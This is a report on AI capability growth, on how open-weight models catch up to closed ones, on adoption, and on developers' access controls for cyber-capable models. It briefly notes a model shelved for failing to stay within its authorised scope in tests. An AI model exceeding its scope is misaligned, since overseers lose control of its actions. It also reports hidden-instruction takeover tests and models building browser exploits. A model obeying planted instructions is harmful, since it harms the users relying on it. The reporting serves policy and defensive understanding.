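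AI will probably help with some parts of development more than others. Suppose building a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the total used would fall only by half, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, which end when the unimproved process becomes the bottleneck. In Burtsev's model, a runaway within one research approach can similarly start, speed up progress for a while and stop as the remaining improvements become harder.

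An acceleration might also be limited to tasks that computers can check, such as mathematics, coding and making algorithms more efficient. The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI. If those abilities do not carry over to other work, AI research could advance quickly while the wider economy changes much less, and a general index might understate the acceleration.

Burtsev also shows that several companies together can pass a threshold that none of them could pass alone. Suppose two companies each have a feedback strength of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Each is below the threshold of 1 by itself, but their combined strength is 1.1. Published research, shared software and engineers who change jobs can carry improvements between them. This acceleration would not necessarily give one company a growing lead, because the same exchanges help rivals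 keep up.

Even in a strong feedback loop, each step would be only a little faster than the last, as AI Impacts notes, so the loop would not strictly produce a discontinuity. But several months of rapid internal acceleration could look like a single jump to people who see only a company's releases.

### Recent growth as two combined curves

A rival model reads the recent trend very differently. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* divides a model's time horizon into two parts:

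time horizon = c × base × (1 + k × reasoning)

The base part covers pre-training and ordinary post-training, and the reasoning part covers training to think step by step. Each follows an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, and c and k are constants. If the base part improves tenfold and levels off just as the reasoning part begins its own tenfold improvement, the total rises a hundredfold and can look like one long exponential. Growth ends when the reasoning part also levels off, unless a third technique takes over.

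In the discussion that Alexander describes, the pseudonymous writer Gwern similarly argued that a trend in language models can consist of many such curves stacked on top of one another, and that it continues only if someone finds the next curve. If so, a smooth trend can be made up of sudden discoveries. It could jump if a new technique arrives early and would plateau if one arrives late.

By the model's estimates, the base curve is steepest on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. This kind of S-shaped curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, so reasoning could at most double the time horizon after June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

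The evidence for these dates is thin. The researchers used results from only 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. They tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them, and their model has more adjustable parameters than METR's. It also assumes that base ability and reasoning multiply each other, which they have not yet verified. They present a plateau only as a plausible alternative to exponential growth.

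Results since then do not favour an early plateau. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, they would have reached about five hours by April 2026, but METR put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its tasks in between. A refitted S-curve could also level off later. GPT-6 Astra's general score was on trend in September 2026 too, but that was only three months after the predicted turning point, too soon for a firm conclusion.

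If time horizons grew to several times their mid-2026 length without a new technique comparable to reasoning, that would be strong evidence against the two-part model. Forecasters would have to decide in advance which techniques count as comparable, because otherwise they could credit any later gain to a breakthrough. They would also need longer tasks than METR's current ones to measure such horizons.

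## How a capability spreads through replication, falling cost and adoption

One developer will probably reach the next large gain before the others, whether it comes early or late. Rivals can match it later by waiting until the same result costs less or by copying part of the leader's work. People and organisations then have to start using the capability, which can take longer than building it did.

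### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling costs spread a capability. Their central quantity is compute efficiency, which relates the money a developer spends on training computation to the performance of the model it gets:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

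As compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers benefit from this effect too, so they can stay ahead while their older capabilities spread.

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, a 200-fold fall in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. Over time, AI chips doubled their operations per dollar about every two years, and image algorithms halved the operations they needed every nine months. Together, these trends imply a similar fall of about 3.6-fold a year.

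If compute efficiency grows g-fold a year, a result that costs the leader C dollars today will cost C ÷ g^t after t years. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget can afford it once g^t reaches 100, which takes ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years.

| Follower's budget, compared with the leader's | Wait if efficiency triples each year | Wait if it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 months | 5 months |
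| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

The leader keeps improving while the follower waits. If a model gains 10 points on some scale whenever efficiency or spending rises tenfold, a leader with a hundred times the follower's budget is 20 points ahead. If efficiency triples each year, the follower reaches the leader's old score after 4.2 years, but by then the leader has also gained 20 points and is still 20 points ahead.

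A leading developer can widen its lead by spending more. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI companies' spending on computation rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest firms. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. By the time a follower can afford to train a model like GPT-3, the leader's higher spending will have produced a stronger one, though it won't have delayed the follower.

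The pattern breaks when the leading model nears a benchmark's maximum score, because it has almost no room to improve while others catch up. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that models had effectively solved within about 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. By late 2024, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched the roughly 96% score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

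Users' needs can also set a ceiling. The Japanese trade publication @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports RedMonk's view that closed models became good enough for much practical work in November 2025, and that open-weight models reached that level in April 2026, or July at the latest. Customers who need only that level have little reason to pay for anything better. For them, the closed models' lead lasted five to eight months, however much the best closed models had improved by then.

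The newsletter Interconnects describes the opposite case, in which closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open ones never fully catch up. Direct competition also keeps a small lead valuable. Pilz and colleagues point out that in algorithmic trading, a slightly faster program can take the whole profit from an opportunity.

### Why followers take months

Much poorer developers have lagged behind the leading ones by much less than the years it would take if they could catch up only by waiting for costs to fall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, and that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10^24, one eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5's weights less than six months after GPT-5 came out, and the model scores 148.2 on the ECI, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

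If algorithms improve threefold a year, overcoming an elevenfold difference in operations should have taken about 2.2 years. Even at tenfold a year, the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress, it would have taken slightly more than one year. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the scores may overstate Kimi K2.5's ability, but neither problem seems large enough to account for the whole difference.

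Part of the explanation is that the followers have considerable resources by ordinary standards. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025 but was worth about $65 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange by July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. @IT also mentions a Chinese national fund of about $8 billion that supports several open-weight developers.

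The leaders still have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it in one year as Z.ai and its rival MiniMax combined. By the calculation above, a tenfold difference in budget corresponds to a lag of one to two years. The spending gap therefore explains why the lag is shorter than four or six years, but not why it is only months.

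Followers also save time by learning from the leader, because a company that knows a method works can skip many of the experiments the leader had to run. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing its training recipe, and DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, the following January. Methods now spread less through official publication. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that new methods were by then spreading mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who changed jobs.

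### Copying outputs and stealing weights

A follower can also send the leading model many questions and train its own model to produce similar answers, a practice called distillation. Answers that include the leading model's reasoning are especially useful, because the follower's model can learn a sequence of steps that it might otherwise have found only after many failed attempts.

This kind of copying costs little compared with training from scratch. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to work out how it reasons. If each reply ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 200 million, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pre-training. Distillation on that scale could make an ability that the follower's base model already has much more reliable, as much of post-training does, but it could not supply the model's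 general knowledge.

The public evidence about distillation consists mostly of accusations. @IT reports that in late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation produced their advances. Large numbers of suspicious requests can show that someone tried to copy a model, but not how much the attempt improved the copier's own model.

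One test is whether followers fall further behind when leaders protect their models' outputs. Closed developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six months in September. The article does not explain who made the estimate or how. Chinese developers were also losing access to rented chips at the time, so even if the gap did widen, it would be unclear which obstacle had caused it.

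Stealing the weights would be a much more complete shortcut, because the thief would have the leader's model itself. Pilz and colleagues warn that rival companies, states and major terrorist groups may try this, but they cite no successful theft from a leading developer. Weights have leaked without a break-in, however. In 2023 someone posted those of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

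Distillation and theft affect the replication lag differently. A company that relies on distillation needs a leading model to learn from and usually ends up somewhat behind it. A thief could get the leader's newest model before the public does, which would make the lag zero or negative, measured from the release date.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI first estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, between January 2023 and October 2025. Its estimate for January to May 2026 is four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

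For the newer estimate, Epoch finds the open-weight model with the highest ECI score as of each day in the period. It then finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous, because Epoch treats the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the index.

If Epoch instead requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grows from four months to six. The longer lag fits better with the 8-point gap, which amounts to almost seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Four months is the better estimate for when open-weight models are plausibly comparable, and six months for when they have probably caught up.

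Which closed model GLM-5.2 matches depends heavily on the test. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, several groups looked for its closed equivalent. AISI ran its own cyber tests. CAISI combined results from many benchmarks, much as the ECI does, into a general score and a cyber score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

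| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined cyber score | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined general score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

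AISI gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 short cyber tasks, which range from problems for technically minded beginners to ones that require more than ten years' experience. Only eight tasks are at that highest level. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, so the result does not come from easy tasks alone.

On the network attack, GLM-5.2 initially progressed about as quickly as Opus 4.6, then stalled after step 11. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of the long task. AISI considers the longer lag weaker evidence because it was measured on only a few simulated networks. But if the pattern holds, open-weight models catch up on isolated skills sooner than on sustained independent work.

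Lyptus Research also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in offensive cyber skills, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months. By coincidence, Lyptus found that the length of task the leading models could complete had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On these figures, when closed models can complete three-hour attack tasks with a 50% success rate, open-weight models can complete tasks of about an hour and a half at the same rate.

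Models that matched earlier ones were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's network attack with a budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro performed about equally well on the short tasks. On the tasks that both solved every time, the average cost fell from $12.50 with Opus 4.5 to $0.28 with V4-Pro, a 45-fold drop in the five months between their releases. Part of the drop may reflect pricing policy, but an attacker or a small business pays less either way.

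### What a matching score leaves out

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most about two months behind. CAISI checked this with PortBench, a test it has not published. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and the score is the share of hidden checks the new version passes. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, a model from February.

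On SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a difference of less than 6 points. On PortBench, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%, a difference of 36 points. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed a similar pattern. Developers may have trained their models on material close to the public test, or spent more effort on improving public scores. SWE-bench Verified also has faulty problems that narrow the differences between the top scores, so contamination doesn't account for all of the 30 extra points. Elsewhere, Epoch AI has also found that open-weight models generally do worse on private tests than their public scores suggest.

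A model's average score can also hide that it lacks the most important ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint testing of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average.

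Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one attempt out of ten. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, and Anthropic had announced it 100 days before Moonshot presented Kimi K3, so the lag to first success was a little over three months. Kimi K3 had not caught up in reliability, since the best closed models now succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. An attacker who can retry without detection may care mainly about first success, while a company that needs dependable work will care about reliability.

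Capability scores also miss differences in safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers tests by the company Gray Swan of how easily hidden instructions in a document or web page can take over a model. Within 15 attacks, the hidden instructions compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. However, the open-weight GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack of this kind that CAISI tried. A business that replaces a closed model with an open-weight one of equal ability may still have to build protections that the closed model's developer had supplied.

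Lag estimates based on public releases also leave out models that closed developers have not released, so the lag behind the most capable model in existence is probably longer.

### The newest estimates

On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public releases on an Artificial Analysis index whose scale stays fixed over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

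Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day, as it does until a new open-weight model improves on the last. This is part of why estimates disagree, since the lag is lowest on the day of a major open release. Raschka measured earlier releases the same way and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. These figures show no steady trend.

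Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) shows why it is risky to infer a trend from the lag. About six months before Raschka's measurement, the company fitted a line to the lag on a single benchmark and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026, the day of that measurement. Doubleword offered the date as a joke and noted that other benchmarks might give different answers.

The lag is longer in computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a very different task, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

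All these estimates measure how long ago a closed model reached the level that open-weight models have now, so they leave out every closed model that nobody has matched yet. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the ECI it scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. The length of that lead can be measured only once an open-weight model reaches the same score. Past lags suggest it will last three to seven months, if followers can still learn from the leaders as easily as before.

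### From availability to use

A model can match the frontier without changing much outside the laboratory. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it attracted. The paper considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 different because they can do many of the coding and other tasks that customers had been paying Anthropic for.

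Economists often describe adoption with an equation that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted, and dF/dt is how fast that share grows. The number p measures how readily people adopt without an example to follow, perhaps because of advertising. The number q measures how strongly existing users influence others. The last factor, 1 − F, is the share who have yet to adopt, which slows growth as it nears zero.

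Take p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, with time in years. At the start F is zero, so adoption grows by 2 percentage points a year. As users accumulate, imitation takes over:

| Years since launch | Share of eventual adopters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 7 | 46% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 15 | 96% |

Adoption grows fastest after ln(q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q) years, which is ln(20) ÷ 0.42, or about 7.1, when it rises by 11 percentage points a year. Doubling p, for example with a large advertising campaign, would move the point of fastest growth to about year 5.2, and doubling q instead would move it to year 4.5, because each adopter would persuade more people. Even a product that no competitor can improve on may take a decade to reach most of its users.

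The equation requires an estimate of how many people will eventually adopt, which early data rarely provide. If 10% of firms use AI and all firms eventually will, adoption is still at an early stage. If only 20% ever will, half of the eventual adopters already use it and growth is about to slow. The equation also assumes that the product doesn't change and counts every adopter equally, whether they use it once a month or all day.

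American firms adopted AI fairly slowly at first. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share that had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. That rise took about 23 months, compared with about 17 on the Bass curve above, which assumes every firm eventually adopts AI. The bureau later broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, which nearly doubled the reported share, so the newer figures can't extend the older series.

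Individuals adopted AI much faster than firms. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by July 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, around a tenth of the world's adults, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025). They sent about 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four a day each. A person can open a free account in a minute, while a firm may have to buy a service, check its security and train staff. The two series also count different things, since a worker who uses ChatGPT without telling the employer is a user in OpenAI's figures but may not appear in the Census Bureau's.

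A country can lead in building AI without leading in its use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 61% in Singapore, 28% in the United States and 16% worldwide. Yet Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. Microsoft estimated adoption partly from activity on its own products, so small differences between countries mean little.

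Once customers have adopted AI, they can change models quickly. OpenRouter is a service that lets companies reach many models through one connection. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's business traffic rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, so the figure does not represent businesses in general, but it shows that the leader can lose customers to a replicated capability within months where price matters and switching is easy. The Chinese model Kimi K3 cost about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Claude Fable 5.

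### Does adoption have a speed limit?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if laboratories continue to advance quickly. They distinguish between inventing better methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Laboratory progress can speed up without adoption speeding up, because people have to learn new skills, managers have to reorganise work, and courts and regulators have to settle who is responsible for mistakes.

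Electricity is a historical example of slow adoption. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor in the same place. The large gains came only after they redesigned their factories around many small motors and retrained the workers, which took about forty years. A hospital that adds a chatbot to its existing paperwork may also gain little at first.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in practice. They also question whether the number of users is a good measure of adoption. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but one estimate found that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, so adoption in the sense of changing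 how work is done had hardly begun.

Part of this argument has held up well. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Epoch concluded that the models could not yet replace its employees, even though few organisations know more about AI or face fewer regulatory obstacles to using it.

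The comparison with electricity has limits, because electrifying a factory required wires, motors and often a new building, while most office workers already have a device that can run a chatbot. Employees can start using one before their managers have a plan. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as they acknowledge using specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. They use the language models mostly for reading, writing and coding, which doesn't require a laboratory to change its equipment or procedures.

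A stronger reply is that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adapting itself. Steam engines could not redesign factories, but an AI agent might learn a company's software, ask colleagues questions and fit into a job designed for a person. New companies could also build their work around AI from the start and take business from older ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that it would still take time to build trust, settle liability and arrange access to private information, and that nobody can learn an organisation's unwritten rules from public text.

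The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from the shortcomings of current models and how much from institutions that would be slow to trust any model. The case for a speed limit would weaken if each new generation of AI spread through firms much faster than the last, and working hours and output changed along with user numbers. It would strengthen if models kept improving while firms used them in the same narrow ways.

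Slow adoption would matter least inside the AI laboratories. It would limit the revenue that pays for their research, but they could still use each new model as soon as training ended.

### Uses that need institutions and uses that need a few people

In medicine, courts, schools and power grids, the pace of adoption will mostly depend on how quickly organisations change. The benefits depend on many people coordinating changes to their work, and one mistake can harm someone who never agreed to take the risk. Even if a model suggests good drug candidates, they still have to go through clinical trials. A replication lag of four or six months makes little difference to the public in these fields, because adoption takes years whichever company's model arrives first.

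The speed of adoption in software falls in between. A single programmer can use a new coding model the afternoon it is released, but a bank that wants the model to maintain its payment system first has to decide who will check the work.

Cyberattacks need only a few capable users, who don't have to persuade customers or satisfy a regulator. If 100,000 people can run a dangerous model and one in 10,000 of them wants to misuse it, there are ten attackers, which would count as almost no adoption on the Bass curve.

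Epoch AI tested how such an attacker might work. When programmers fix a flaw in a browser, the fix may be visible before the updated version reaches users, so an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 used this method to build working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker has to adopt the new capability only once, while Firefox's more than 200 million users are each protected only after installing the update.

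As Narayanan and Kapoor stress, defenders can use AI too, but some cannot act within the replication lag. AISI measured that lag at four to seven months, which is ample time for a browser maker but very little for a hospital that updates its equipment once a year.

@IT notes that biological and nuclear weapons involve far greater practical obstacles than attacks on software, since their makers also need materials, equipment and physical skill. Even a cyberattacker may face defenders of a kind that AISI's simulations lacked, and would have to rent or own powerful hardware to run Kimi K3, which is too large for an ordinary computer. These obstacles reduce the number of capable attackers, but attackers still do not have to wait for an organisation to change.

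## How developers decide who gets access

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can try to repeat the Firefox experiment. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable overall, but ordinary customers can't use it for this because Anthropic blocks requests to write exploits. A developer loses this kind of control if it releases the model's weights.

### From staff-only use to downloadable weights

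Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged access: the developer lets in larger groups over time, or releases larger versions one after another.
3. Hosted access: people use the model through a website or app that the developer runs.
4. Cloud-based or API access: customers' own programs send requests to the model over the internet.
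5. Downloadable access: people can copy the weights and run them on their own machines.
6. Fully open: people also get the training data, code and documentation.

The second level is a release timetable, which a developer can combine with any of the later levels. Solaiman is mainly concerned with the trade-off between closed systems, which concentrate power in the companies that own them, and open ones, which make it harder to limit harm. She found that large companies tended to keep their powerful systems closed, while organisations founded on principles of openness released theirs.

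In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) had already argued for the middle of this range. Under structured access, people send requests to an AI system without getting a copy of it. The developer has to restrict what they can do with the system and stop them from removing the restrictions. The second task is very difficult when the software is on a user's own computer, because the user can modify it. Shevlane therefore preferred cloud services.

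The developer's powers depend on the form of access:

| Who can use the model | Refuse requests | Monitor use | Ban users | Change the model | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Yes | Yes, within the limits of privacy agreements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The public, through a service | Yes | Yes, within the same limits | Yes, but they may open new accounts | Yes | Yes |
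| Anyone who downloads the weights | Only through training that users can undo | No | No | Only by publishing a new version | No |

The first three rows are nearly the same. Monitoring 50 million customers is much harder than monitoring 50 partners, but the developer can still switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June 2026 on a US government order.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example of a staged release. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text, so in February it published only a version with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November, after it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

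The delay gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions. But OpenAI was releasing weights, so it could stop at any stage but could not withdraw what it had already released. It was also not the only one deciding, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model, the same size as OpenAI's largest, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Most staged releases of frontier models now happen through a service, where the developer can reverse a step that goes badly.

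### Using a model before selling it

Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* reports that thousands of Google employees were already using Gemini 4 Argon when the company announced it on 30 September 2026. Google credits a group of Argon agents with finding ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in its data centres, at a time when its competitors could not yet buy the model.

Internal use of a model can also give a company dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in computer security, after its training ended and found two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined the flaws to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. For a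 time, though, OpenAI knew about the flaws and had a model that could find more, and its own rules determined what it did with them.

A company can also decide not to sell a model at all. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. In late November, OpenAI's help page for its security programme covered GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models numbered 6.1, but not GPT-6.1 Astra; customers got its successor instead. A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it itself.

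### Who gets into the trusted-access programmes

Developers now often run trusted-access programmes, a stage between internal use and public release in which vetted users get capabilities withheld from everyone else. Anthropic began one, Project Glasswing, in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants.

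In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before using the model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

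Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a broader scheme in October, which absorbed Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out the terms of the scheme's three tiers. Two of them cover penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

| Tier | Who can qualify | What Anthropic permits |
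|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, and finding and confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Security-testing firms, and teams in companies or governments that play the attacker; no individuals | The same, plus authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks |
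| Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test high-risk systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The widest range of work, with the fewest blocks |

Anthropic aims to answer applications for the first tier within a few days, while applications for the second can take weeks. Even in the second tier, it blocks ransomware and tests of high-risk safety systems in real time. It reviews applicants for the third tier together with the US government. Glasswing members moved into the third tier without a new review for the models they already used.

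OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as developing exploits. On 5 November 2026 the company launched GPT-6 Cyber for selected Red customers. It was OpenAI's first specialised security model with a "Critical" rating, up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports. A company that wants to use it has to go through several stages, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes:

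1. The company applies, and an identity-checking firm called Persona verifies the business.
2. OpenAI checks whether the applicant is suitable and decides which tier it can have.
3. OpenAI decides separately whether a Red customer can use GPT-6 Cyber.
4. The customer sets up single sign-on, so that staff log in through one system that the company controls. By default, OpenAI also accepts programs' requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list.
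5. An administrator turns on access for particular staff or projects, since approval alone changes nothing.

The customer can then test only systems that it owns or has explicit permission to test. It cannot resell the access or build it into a product for its own customers. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. At launch, OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Red customers within weeks, but in late November those customers still needed separate approval for it.

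OpenAI has narrowed access for individuals. In August it offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, and told individual users to adopt hardware security keys (small devices that confirm a login) from September. By late November individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red access as an exception.

Google restricted access for a much shorter period through its own programme, Fairwind. It first offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners, limited use to approved teams and banned reselling or sharing access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. About two weeks later it opened Argon to paying customers worldwide. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, told CNBC that starting with defenders gave Google more confidence and got the model to them as soon as possible.

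These checks establish who a customer is and what work it plans to do, but not what its employees will do later. So the developers also want to monitor use, which conflicts with some customers' demands that nobody store their data. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. It plans to let eligible companies store this data in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems can still check for misuse.

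### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview as a whole, although most of its abilities had nothing to do with hacking. Nine weeks later it found a way to withhold only the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model under two names. Everyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards, while a small group of approved organisations could use Mythos, which had some of the safeguards removed.

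The current pair works the same way. Programs called classifiers check requests to Fable 5.2 for high-risk security work and most biology research. An older Anthropic model answers the requests they block, Opus 4.8 for security and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both versions at the same price, so customers need approval to use Mythos but don't pay more for it.

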